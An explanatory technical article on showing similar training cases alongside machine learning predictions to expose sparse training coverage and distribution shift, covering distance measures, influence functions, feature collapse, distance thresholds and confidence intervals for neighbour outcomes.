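# Using similar training cases to reveal data shift and gaps in training data

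## What similar training cases can show about a prediction

Developers fit a machine learning model to past examples. Alongside a prediction, they can show the examples most like the new input and how they turned out. Researchers call this case-based explanation. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants saw explanations of this kind for software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Position* (Dodge, 2022) reprints one of them: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)."

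Each of the ten people is a training case, which is one example from the model's training data, including its recorded outcome. A neighbour is a training case that is close to the new input on a stated measure of similarity. Iliana's neighbour count, the number of training cases within a stated distance of her, is ten. The distance is zero because the note includes only exact matches. Label agreement is the share of neighbours whose recorded outcome matches the model's prediction. The model predicted that Iliana would reoffend, and six of her ten neighbours were recorded as reoffending, so the label agreement is 60 per cent.

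Cases called "identical" here match on the five features the model used: race (two groups), age in five bands, prior convictions in five bands, the degree of the charge, and whether the person had a juvenile record. These features allow 200 combinations for 4,222 training cases, or about 21 people per combination on average. Two "identical" people may still differ in everything the file leaves out. Dodge points out that leaving out a feature can also change which case counts as nearest, so distances are less trustworthy the more the recorded features miss. Photographs and free text almost never match exactly, so a neighbour count means little unless the reader knows how far the search extended.

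### Why average accuracy and confidence are not enough

Training aims at a total. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, write out the objective for a model that sorts inputs into classes. Given n training cases with inputs x₁ … xₙ and recorded outcomes y₁ … yₙ, the learning algorithm picks the model h that maximises

Σⱼ 1[yⱼ = h(xⱼ)]

where the bracket contributes 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Every case weighs the same, so a rare kind of input hardly moves the sum. If a group supplies one case in a hundred, a model that gets every member of the group wrong can still score 99 per cent. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, found a milder version of this in criminal records from the United States: a classifier with acceptable results on a random test set could do badly on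 minority groups, and it improved on them once the training data held more of their cases.

A prediction can have a high confidence score even when few or no training cases resembled the input, because the model computes the score with the same parameters it fitted for overall performance. Logistic regression, the type of model that made the prediction about Iliana, adds up a weight for each feature value and converts the sum into a probability. The calculation does not count similar training cases, so the result can be 95 per cent for a combination of feature values that no training case had.

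Shahbazi and Asudeh extend the objection to prediction intervals and conformal prediction, methods that return a range or set of answers with a chosen error rate. That rate holds on average over the whole data set but may not hold for a small group within it. In their experiments, these methods did not capture the uncertainty of inputs in regions with little training data. Independent replication would be useful because they were arguing for their own competing measure, but the point about averages does not depend on these experiments.

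Shahbazi and Asudeh's measure separates two reasons to doubt a prediction: there may be too few training cases near the input, or there may be plenty whose outcomes conflict. The number of neighbours and their distance from the input help show whether there are too few, and the agreement among their labels shows whether they conflict. If there are only three neighbours and all agree with the prediction, more data of this kind would help. An even split among 500 neighbours instead suggests that the recorded features cannot separate the outcomes. They imagine a judge with a bail request who wants to set a risk prediction aside and has to give a reason. The judge can write that the model's data set does not represent people like this defendant.

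### Sparse coverage and distribution shift

Coverage is sparse when a region of possible inputs has too few training cases to support predictions there. Asudeh and colleagues count the training cases that match a given combination of attributes and compare the count with a threshold. They suggest a threshold of about 30 as a rule of thumb, and cite advice from survey research to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. Iliana's ten matches are too few by that rule, and a share out of ten has a wide margin of error anyway. One of their examples is a Nikon camera feature that checked whether the people in a picture had their eyes open. The training data included too few East Asian faces, and the software classified many open eyes as closed.

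Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

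In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs come to have different outcomes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller that uses the number of vehicles in each lane. The same count may be followed by very different traffic from what followed it in the training data. Papers define the term differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for cases in which P(x) stays fixed, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to new classes that appear only after training.

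An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the training data was drawn from, such as a photograph of a teapot given to the camera's eye detector. One such photograph barely changes the overall mix of inputs, whereas a shift is a difference between two datasets. Sparse coverage is a property of the training data alone, so it exists even if no one is using the model.

Coverage can therefore be sparse even without data shift. Suppose that one defendant in 500 has some combination of features, and that the developers draw 4,222 training cases in perfect proportion to the population. They will have about eight people with that combination, and the courts will continue to see such people at the same rate as in the training data. Asudeh and colleagues argue more generally that training data must include enough cases from uncommon categories as well as be representative. The obvious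 remedy is to collect extra cases of the rare kind, but this deliberately introduces a small covariate shift, because the training mix then differs from the mix in use.

A shift can also leave every new input well covered by the training data. For example, a vision model might be trained on images that are 90% daytime and 10% night, then used by a customer who drives only by day. The mix of inputs has changed, but the typical new image has more similar training images than before, so the model will probably be more accurate than its test score suggests.

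Concept shift is harder to see in retrieved cases because it can leave neighbour counts and distances unchanged. The neighbours still carry the outcomes recorded at the time, so 95 per cent of them can agree with a prediction that stopped being correct last year. Only recent outcomes will reveal the change. Few or distant neighbours are a reason to investigate further, but they do not by themselves show whether the data has shifted or the input was always rare.

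### From reasoning with cases to explaining with them

The idea of answering with past examples comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, compare it to a physician who sees a patient, remembers a similar one from two weeks earlier, and works from that diagnosis. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve the most similar cases, reuse their contents, revise the proposed solution after testing it, and retain the new experience.

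They trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and name CYRUS as its first system. Janet Kolodner built CYRUS at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In law, where precedent matters, Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, a program that used earlier cases to construct arguments for both parties instead of a single answer.

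A program that reasons from cases can explain itself by showing the case it used. A neural network has no comparable case to show, so Nugent and Cunningham (2005) proposed presenting the network's own training cases as evidence for its predictions. Others had already used similar cases in this way. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date the first true pairings of a network with a case-retrieval system to 1999, when a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology ran the two side by side on the same data. The network made the predictions, and the retrieval system used feature weights from the network to find similar cases to explain them.

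In the same year, *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) used the trained model itself to measure distance. The model was a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the paper compared patients by the activity each one produced in the network's hidden layer. A list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input internally is now called an embedding.

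In an example from Keane and Kenny, an image classifier mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 0. Its nearest training cases all carry the label 0, so label agreement is perfect, but anyone who looks at them sees shapes that could pass for a 6. The fault is in that part of the training data, and the figures alone would not have revealed it. The nearest case is not always the most useful one to show, and Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, recommend choosing cases for their value as explanations. For a long time, there was little evidence that showing people similar cases helps them. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, identified 21 distinct systems that paired a network with case retrieval in this way, and found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

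Dodge has since argued against using case-based explanations for models that don't retrieve or reuse training cases when they predict. A logistic regression, for example, doesn't look up similar people when it assesses Iliana. His objection is about soundness, or how truthfully an explanation describes what the model did. He would keep such explanations for models like k-nearest-neighbours, which predict directly from the closest training cases. For other models, the figures offered to justify a prediction can contradict it. In the reoffending study, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the identical training cases had the outcome the model predicted.

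This objection seems right if the reader takes "6 of 10" as the reason for the prediction. It is much weaker if the reader takes the figures as a description of the training data. The data set contains ten matching people, six of whom reoffended, whatever model someone fits to it, and Dodge himself accepts that the cases can provide important context. A contradiction between the prediction and the similar cases is then useful because it shows the user where to be careful. It does not prove the model wrong. When there are few matches, a model that draws on thousands of other cases may well do better than a majority vote among five.

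### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Whether people become more careful is a separate question, and studies measure it in ways that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson showed people predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, each with a similar past case, and asked whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions. They answered on a five-point scale and did not have to decide whether to let anyone drive.

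Reliance is measured by whether a person follows the advice, which they may do without trusting it. A clerk, for example, may distrust a score but follow it because overruling it means paperwork. More reliance is not always better. The reoffending model was right for about 67 per cent of its test cases, so someone who followed every prediction would be wrong about the other third. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and similar training cases can help with that only if they tend to look different when the model is wrong. Dodge quotes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations by example seemed to persuade people to follow advice "even when incorrect", and left them no better at the task than people who had no explanation.

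## Choosing what counts as similar and retrieving the cases

### Where to measure the distance

The search behind Iliana's note kept only exact matches, so anyone with the file can check the result. Exact matching stops working as more features are recorded for each person. Five more yes-or-no features would turn the 200 possible combinations into 6,400, more than the 4,222 training cases, and many people would have few matches or none. Exact matching also excludes near misses, so a defendant one year outside Iliana's age band is left out of the count, just like one who differs from her in every respect.

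A weighted distance does allow for near misses. If xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of feature j for the new input and for a training case, and wⱼ is the weight of that feature, the distance is

d(x, x′) = √ Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

Features are measured in different units, so developers usually rescale each one by its spread. Otherwise, a £500 difference in income would outweigh a forty-year difference in age. They then decide which features should count for more, either by asking experts or by taking the weights from the trained model, as the Korean group did in 1999. Weights from the model can hide shift, because a feature that the model barely uses gets a weight near zero. If that feature has changed since training, the distances will barely reflect it.

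Photographs and free text have no short list of features to weight, so developers compare embeddings, the vectors of numbers that one layer of the trained network produces for each input. They run every training case through the network once, store its embedding, and compare the new input's embedding with the stored ones. They can use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, cosine similarity, or the dot product. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their magnitude. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it grows with their magnitude.

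Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared these options on six data sets of images, texts and tables. They first checked how often the most similar training case had the class that the model predicted for the test input. On average, the classes matched for 62 per cent of inputs with Euclidean distance on the raw data and 88 per cent with the same distance on the network's last hidden layer. The dot product on that layer gave only 58 per cent, because a training case whose vector has very large values can rank first even when it points in a quite different direction from the new input's vector.

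Their second comparison is more relevant to finding gaps. They merged the original classes at random into two new ones, so that cats and frogs might both become class A, trained models on the new labels, and checked whether the most similar case came from the same original class. Cosine similarity on the last hidden layer succeeded 64 per cent of the time, hardly better than on the raw data (62 per cent), but using all the hidden layers together succeeded 74 per cent of the time. The results varied widely between data sets, but the pattern makes sense because the last layer mainly has to separate A from B and can lose the information that distinguishes a cat from a frog. A kind of input that is missing from the training data will rarely have its own label, so a builder looking for gaps needs those finer distinctions and should try earlier layers too.

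### A fixed radius or the k nearest

Once a distance is defined, the program can return either every training case within a fixed radius of the new input or the k nearest cases, however far away they are. In an invented example, a lender's training data contains five borrowers with incomes of £10,000, £14,000, £17,000, £21,000 and £24,000. All of them repaid except the one on £17,000. The model predicts that two new applicants, on £18,000 and £55,000, will both repay.

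| | Applicant on £18,000 | Applicant on £55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of the 3 nearest cases | £17,000, £21,000, £14,000 | £24,000, £21,000, £17,000 |
| Distances | £1,000, £3,000, £4,000 | £31,000, £34,000, £38,000 |
| Label agreement among the 3 nearest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Neighbour count within £10,000 | 5 | 0 |

For both applicants, two of the three most similar borrowers repaid. The k-nearest rule always returns k cases if the training data contain that many, so only the distances or the number of cases within a radius can show that the lender has never dealt with anyone like the second applicant.

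The radius rule needs a sensible radius. If the radius is too small, almost every input has a neighbour count of zero, and if it is too large, the applicant on £55,000 gains five neighbours. A lender can debate whether £10,000 is a large difference in income, but a distance of 12.7 in an embedding is meaningful only when compared with the usual distances between training cases. Showing both the k nearest cases with their distances and the count within a radius takes little more work than showing either alone.

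Dodge lists another rule, which widens the search until it finds k cases with one particular label. For the applicant on £55,000, retrieving the three nearest borrowers who repaid would make label agreement three out of three. This rule may suit someone who wants examples of a class, but it excludes the conflicting outcomes that a user should see.

He also objects that the same radius means different things in different places. Moving by one radius may change the prediction close to the model's decision boundary, the line where its prediction flips, but it never will far from the boundary. This is a good reason not to read "close" as "would get the same decision". The objection matters less for the neighbour count, which is only the number of nearby cases, and a boundary running through the neighbourhood will often show up as mixed labels.

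### Searching large collections

An exact search computes the distance from the new input to every training case. For 4,222 people this is instant. For half a million texts with embeddings of 1,024 numbers, each query takes about 500 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. With a billion cases, or thousands of queries a second, most developers use an approximate index.

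One common kind of index groups the training cases into clusters in advance and searches only the few clusters closest to the new input. Another links each case to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the input. Both save time by skipping most of the collection, so they can miss some of the nearest cases. Engineers measure accuracy by recall, the share of the true k nearest cases that the index returns.

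Missed neighbours can make coverage look sparse, so a recall of 95 per cent, which would satisfy most online shops, is more of a problem in a search for gaps. An index that computes exact distances for the cases it examines can miss neighbours but cannot invent them, so its errors make the neighbour count too low and the nearest distance too large. Some indexes also compress the embeddings to save memory, and their distances can be wrong in either direction.

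Average recall can hide the problem if developers measure it on typical inputs, because the count matters for the unusual ones. The practical remedy is to run an exact search whenever the approximate count falls below the warning threshold. This adds little computation if only a small share of inputs triggers it. The training text of large language models is even larger and needs other methods.

### Why influence is not similarity

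Some tools rank training cases by their effect on the model instead of their distance from the input. An influence function estimates how the model's error on the new input would change if developers gave one training case slightly more weight and trained again. Retraining for every case would take far too long, so the method approximates the answer:

influence of case i = g_newᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ measures how the error on training case i changes with each model parameter, and g_new measures the same for the new input. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how the average training error curves near the fitted parameters.

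The influence formula has no radius, and one case always ranks first, so influence cannot show that a region has no training cases. It is useful instead for finding the cases that affected a prediction, including mislabelled ones that a developer should correct.

High-influence cases also tend to be odd ones. If the model fits a training case badly, that case has a large gradient and affects predictions everywhere. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) retrieved the most helpful training case for each of 10,000 test images. This produced only 2,704 different cases for a logistic regression on handwritten digits and 2,279 for a small network on photographs of objects. The logistic regression fitted the retrieved digits badly, giving their recorded labels an average probability of 0.17.

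One example comes from a network that guesses the language of a surname. For "Vasyukov", which the network classified as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. A user would learn very little about Vasyukov from them.

RelatIF corrects ordinary influence functions by dividing each case's influence by the size of the change that the case makes to the whole model, so a case that moves every prediction loses its advantage. The number of different cases returned rose above 8,000 in both experiments, and for the name Vasyukov the method returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names with the same ending. The results still differed from those of a nearest-neighbour search. On the photographs, RelatIF's results overlapped with the nearest neighbours in raw pixels by 2.6 to 5.6 per cent, and those of ordinary influence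 functions by about 1 per cent.

The correction can also hide relevant cases. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, studied training cases that the model fits badly because they partly resemble another class. In a classifier of dogs and fish, such pictures kept reappearing as explanations for unrelated images, and RelatIF reduced this. But they also imposed rules on a collection of text messages, for example that every message in French is spam, and confirmed that the model had learned them. For messages that fell under a rule, 76 to 82 per cent of the cases retrieved by influence functions also fell under it, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for RelatIF. The cases from which the model had learned the rule, and those that broke it, had high loss, and RelatIF had moved them down the ranking.

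Gradients raise another difficulty for anyone who wants to report label agreement. Hanawa and colleagues recommend ranking cases by the cosine between their gradients, which returned a case of the predicted class 99.6 per cent of the time. They show that for logistic regression this measure is a product:

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The first factor compares the residuals (the predicted probabilities minus the label), using the model's own prediction as the label of the new input. The second compares the inputs. With two classes, the first factor is 1 when the training case has the predicted label and −1 when it does not. For Iliana, this measure would rank the six identical people who reoffended at the top of all 4,222 cases and the four who did not at the bottom. The top cases would then all agree because the measure uses their labels to rank them. Such a measure may help to justify a prediction,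 but the user cannot also rely on it to check whether the labels conflict.

### How similarity misleads

Missing features make coverage look better than it is. Dodge compares a missing feature in a data set to a missing dimension in a drawing. In his example, the nearest cases to a point are A, then B, then C. Removing one of the two features makes B the nearest, and removing the other makes C the nearest. In a weighted distance, every recorded feature adds zero or more to the total, so leaving one out can never move cases further apart. The number of neighbours within a fixed radius can therefore rise but never fall. Dodge contrasts chess, where the board records everything about the position, with car insurance, where a driver's file omits things like appetite for risk. A driver may have hundreds of close neighbours in the data but drive quite differently from all of them.

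Irrelevant features do the reverse, making the data look sparser than they are. Suppose the lender's data also include the day of the month on which each person was born, and the distance treats one day as equal to £1,000. The applicant on £18,000 was born on the 3rd and the borrower on £17,000 was born on the 28th, so they are now 25 units apart. A borrower on £24,000 who was born on the 5th is only about 6 units from the applicant and becomes the nearest case, even though the day of birth is irrelevant.

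Distances also become hard to tell apart when cases have very many features. If two points each have d independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, their squared distance has an average of d/6 and a standard deviation of about 1.18/√d times that average. The standard deviation is therefore 84 per cent of the average with two features but under 4 per cent with a thousand, so the nearest case is barely nearer than a random one. The effect is weaker in real data because the features are related. Still, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, give this kind of difficulty as the reason for measuring distances between images in an embedding instead of between pixels.

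A more serious problem with the embedding is feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same embedding as a familiar one. This can happen because the training penalty for wrong labels does not require the network to preserve differences that do not affect the labels of the training cases. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane, then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line, and one point from a part of the plane with no training data ended up in the same place as the training data. A nearest-neighbour search in that embedding would have found many close neighbours for this point, quite possibly all with the same label.

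They measured the effect with two methods that turn distances in an embedding into a confidence score. The networks had learned to classify photographs of objects, and they tested whether the scores could distinguish those photographs from pictures of house numbers. The results give the chance that a random house number gets a lower confidence score than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method scored 0.498 with an ordinary network and 0.959 with a network constrained to preserve distances. The other method rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Part of the improvement may come from the constrained network's newer architecture. The network behind the score of 0.498 classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty*, a paper from 2022, makes the same point with a toy example in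 which two networks perform equally well but only one has collapsed features.

The usual constraint puts a floor and a ceiling on how far the network may shrink or stretch distances. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it as

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

where d_I is the distance between two inputs, d_F is the distance between their embeddings, and K_L and K_U are constants. The floor prevents collapse, and the ceiling keeps small changes in an input from throwing its embedding far away. In practice, developers approximate the constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. In two older architectures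 without these features, the clothes landed in regions as dense with training cases as the digits did. In a network with both features, the two groups separated.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. It also tests an alternative remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from the embedding, and finds that some features can still collapse completely.

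The constraint needs a distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation in effect uses Euclidean distance, which is somewhat circular, because the embedding was introduced to avoid the weakness of that distance on images. The constraint therefore reduces the risk of collapse but does not guarantee that the embedding preserves the differences that matter to a user. Showing the retrieved cases is an easy safeguard. If the nearest neighbours of a picture of a shirt are five handwritten digits, anyone can see that something is wrong, however small the distances are.

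### When neighbours explain the model

Dodge's objection about soundness applies to any model that does not base its predictions on neighbouring cases, even when the similarity measure is good. He estimates from a survey by the data-science site Kaggle that k-nearest-neighbour models made up at most 3.3 per cent of the models in its 2021 competitions, so the objection applies to nearly all the models people use.

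Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) argue in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* that the neighbours found by searching an embedding take no part in the prediction, and that nothing guarantees the model treats them and the new input in the same way. They therefore train a second network that does use training cases to make its predictions. It selects a fixed set of these cases, called prototypes, and in the simplest version its output is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to them. The system can display each prototype's contribution as a number, and low total similarity warns that the input may be an outlier. However, a prototype may represent one training case or thousands of similar ones, so the display doesn't show how many training cases resemble the new input.

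Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model on a classification task as usual, store the embeddings of the training cases, and replace only the network's final step with a simple prediction method. In the version most relevant here, the k nearest training cases vote on the label, so listing those cases fully explains the vote.

They tested it with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with the original networks, accuracy changed by between −0.77 and +0.96 percentage points. But with DeBERTa-large, the most accurate of the three models, the share of toxic statements that the system caught fell by 5.63 points, from about 74 to 68 per cent, although a smaller share of the statements it flagged were false alarms. A moderator might not accept that trade-off. Both tasks sort short English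 texts into a few classes, so these tests don't show how performance would change on images or much longer documents.

Wrapper Boxes answer Dodge's objection for a developer willing to deploy the wrapper. As Su and colleagues state, the list does not explain the original network, which can decide differently on the same input. The embedding also remains opaque, so a user can see which cases voted but not why the network placed them close together. Feature collapse would affect the vote as much as the display.

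The wrapper gives people a way to contest a decision. For every test input, Su and colleagues could find a set of training cases whose removal reversed the nearest-neighbour vote. For half of the toxic statements, removing 211 cases or fewer was enough. They left the embedding unchanged during this test, even though the removed cases had helped to train it. Showing users fewer cases than voted can also mislead them. If the few cases shown would have voted the other way, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest ones whose majority matches the prediction. That is the wrong choice for a user looking for weak spots in the data, who needs to see the disagreement.

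Developers who keep their original model can still make the narrower claim that neighbours describe the training data. How narrow that claim is depends on the similarity measure. A count of exact matches, like Iliana's, depends only on the data file. The statement "The training data contain ten images close to this one in the network's embedding" also depends on the network, so it could change after the next round of training. It is still useful because it concerns the distinctions available to the model, but its wording should not suggest that a person would find the images alike or that they caused the prediction.

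### Checking a similarity measure

Builders can test a measure before they show its results. Hanawa and colleagues first replace the trained model with one that has random parameters and rank the training cases again. If the ranking stays nearly the same, the measure does not depend on what the model learned. Measures on the last hidden layer passed, apart from the dot product. Those on all the hidden layers failed, with correlations above 0.7 between the two rankings on some data sets. Distances on the raw data fail automatically because they never involve the model. They therefore cannot explain the model, but this does not matter for the claim about the file. Independence from the model is even an advantage there, because feature collapse cannot affect these distances.

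The test with merged classes is worth repeating on the builder's own data, with random choice as the baseline. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) puts that baseline at 1/C for C classes of equal size, or 10 per cent for ten classes. The simpler test, whether the nearest case has the predicted class, needs more care. Hanawa and colleagues treat a mismatch as a failure of the measure, since a user would find it illogical to be told that an image is a cat because a similar one was a dog. But in a search for weak spots, the measure should turn up some mismatches, and a score close to 100 per cent may only mean that the labels have leaked into the measure.

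Neither test shows whether a region with no training data will look empty in the embedding. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes a direct test of this. The builder removes every training example with a chosen feature, such as night-time images for a driving system, retrains the model, and runs it on both the remaining training data and the removed examples. If the night-time images have neighbour counts as high and distances as small as those of daytime images, the embedding does not separate the two and will not reveal the gap in use. Retraining is necessary because a network that has already seen night-time images may have learned to distinguish them from daytime ones. Each feature requires its own training run, and the test covers only the features that someone thought to leave out.

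Two other checks take less computation because they need no retraining. One is to measure how often each training case is retrieved for different inputs, as Nematov and colleagues did, and to inspect the most frequent ones by hand. The other is to count each input's neighbours twice, once using recorded features such as the time of day or the camera model and once using the embedding. Inputs with almost no neighbours on the first count and hundreds on the second are the most likely to reveal a collapsed feature.

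## Judging whether the training data support one prediction

### Four readings of a retrieved set

A person looking at retrieved cases needs to compare their distance with the usual distance, and their recorded outcomes with the model's prediction. Together, these comparisons give four common readings.

The training data support a prediction best when they contain many cases close to the new input, and those cases had the outcome the model now predicts. The training data then give no reason to doubt the prediction, but the user still can't rule out concept shift or an important feature missing from the records.

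Many close cases with mixed outcomes suggest that the input is ambiguous, meaning that the recorded features do not determine its outcome. How much label agreement a prediction needs depends on how common the predicted outcome is. Suppose one card payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and four of the twenty payments most similar to a new one were fraudulent. Label agreement with a fraud alert is only 20 per cent, but that is 200 times the usual rate of fraud, so an analyst should take the alert seriously.

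If the search finds few cases, or only distant ones, either the training data cover this kind of input sparsely or the input is unlike anything the developers collected. The outcomes of the retrieved cases are then weak evidence, even if they are all the same. Shahbazi and Asudeh illustrate this with invented data in which the true boundary between two classes is a circle, but the model has learned a straight line. Two new points lie far from the training cases, and the nearest cases to each all belong to the class the model predicts. The model is right about only one of the points, and the retrieved cases give no way to tell which. It is worth checking for a data-entry error first, because an income typed in pence instead of pounds will also have no close neighbours.

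A prediction needs the most investigation when most of the close training cases contradict it, because the conflict can have several causes. The model may have smoothed over a small group whose outcomes differ from those around it, in which case the neighbours are the better guide. The model may be right if the neighbours are mislabelled, or if it uses a feature to which the similarity measure gives little weight. The input may also belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and then gave it an 8. The network classified the 8 as a 3, although in the embedding it was closer to training images of a 2. Both labels were wrong, and the disagreement between them was a sign that the image might not belong to any of the trained classes.

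### Setting a threshold for distance

To call a neighbour distant, the builder has to know which distances are ordinary. One way is to hold back some cases before training, say 999 of them, and run the same search on each. The builder records the distance from each held-out case to its tenth-nearest training case, then does the same for the new input and counts how many held-out cases are at least as far from their tenth neighbour. With b for that count and m for the number of held-out cases, the result is

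p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If 4 of the 999 held-out cases are farther away than the new input, its rank-based p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The added ones count the new input itself, so p can't fall below 0.001, however strange the input. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out cases, it is equally likely to have any rank, so about 5 in 1,000 ordinary inputs will get a p-value this low. This doesn't assume any particular distribution of distances.

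The tenth neighbour is a compromise because the nearest case may be a fluke, such as a duplicate record, while using the hundredth would make a group with 40 good training cases look sparse. Builders who prefer to show a neighbour count can use the same held-out cases to choose the radius, for example the radius within which the median held-out case has 50 neighbours.

Choosing a threshold for p means choosing how many false alarms to accept. At 0.01, a lender with 2,000 applications a day will flag about 20 ordinary ones. Suppose that one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the threshold catches every one. Among 100,000 inputs, it will flag 100 unfamiliar ones and 999 ordinary ones, so a flagged input is only about 9 per cent likely to be unfamiliar, not 99 per cent. Judging whether many flags together indicate a shift requires a separate calculation.

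Shahbazi and Asudeh rank the new input against the training cases instead of held-out ones. This is reasonable for distances between recorded features, provided that no case counts as its own neighbour. It is riskier for distances in a network's embedding, because the network was fitted to the training cases and may place them closer together than new cases of the same kind. The threshold would then be too low.

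The false-alarm rate is also an average, so like average accuracy, it can hide differences between groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants and all its members are far from the training data, a threshold of 0.01 can flag nearly all of them and nobody else. The flags are correct, because these applicants do differ from the training data, but the builder should know that one group is getting all the extra checks.

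Shahbazi and Asudeh object to any fixed cut-off because two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of it, so that one gets a full warning and the other gets none. Showing the value of p next to the flag largely solves this problem.

### Why the number of neighbours matters as well as the percentage

Six of Iliana's ten matches reoffended. If the file had held 1,000 matches and 600 had reoffended, the percentage would be the same but the evidence much stronger. Wilson's formula turns a share p̂ of n cases into a range:

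[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. Six of 10 gives an interval of about 31 to 83 per cent, so the ten matches are compatible with a group in which most people reoffend and with one in which most do not. Sixty of 100 gives about 50 to 69 per cent, and 600 of 1,000 gives about 57 to 63 per cent. The formula also gives a sensible range when the neighbours are unanimous, whereas simpler formulas give a range of zero width. If all three of three neighbours agree with the model, the interval runs from 44 to 100 per cent.

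The interval assumes that the neighbours are independent draws from a group in which everyone has the same chance of the outcome. Ten loans to two borrowers, for example, aren't independent and are closer to two cases than ten. The interval also assumes that the neighbours were chosen without using their outcomes, so it isn't valid for gradient-based rankings that sort cases by their labels. It covers only chance variation, not error from wrong labels or concept shift.

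Most importantly, the interval describes the neighbours, and the new input may not belong with them. A search can always narrow the interval by returning more cases, but those cases are less and less similar to the input. For the applicant earning £55,000 in the lender's example, a search that returned thousands of borrowers earning under £25,000 would give a precise repayment rate for people unlike the applicant. A display should therefore drop the interval, or at least place a warning beside it, when the distance is past the threshold.

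### A confidence score from similar cases

Several researchers have combined such figures into a single score. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, wanted a score that users could understand and predict for themselves. Their program keeps a store of cases with known outcomes and retrieves a set S of cases similar to the new input. It then splits S into S⁺, the cases whose outcome matches the system's current advice, and S⁻, the rest. Each case has a weight w, which can depend on its similarity to the input, and the score is

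C = ( Σ w over S⁺ − Σ w over S⁻ ) / Σ w over S

The score runs from −1, when every similar case contradicts the advice, to +1, when every one supports it. If all the cases have equal weight, the score is label agreement on a different scale. Iliana's six matches out of ten give a score of (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest explaining the score by telling the user in how many similar past cases the advice "was correct". The formula compares the outcomes of those cases with what the system advises now, not with what it advised then, though a reader will probably take the count as the system's track record. The count equals the track record for exact matches, because the model gives identical inputs identical predictions, but it can differ for cases that are merely close, since some may lie across the decision boundary and have received the opposite advice.

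A real track record would be useful too, but the builder must compute it on held-out cases. The random forests tested, which take a vote among many decision trees, classified 100 per cent of their training cases correctly but only 74 per cent of new heart patients. A track record computed on training cases would therefore have been perfect for every patient.

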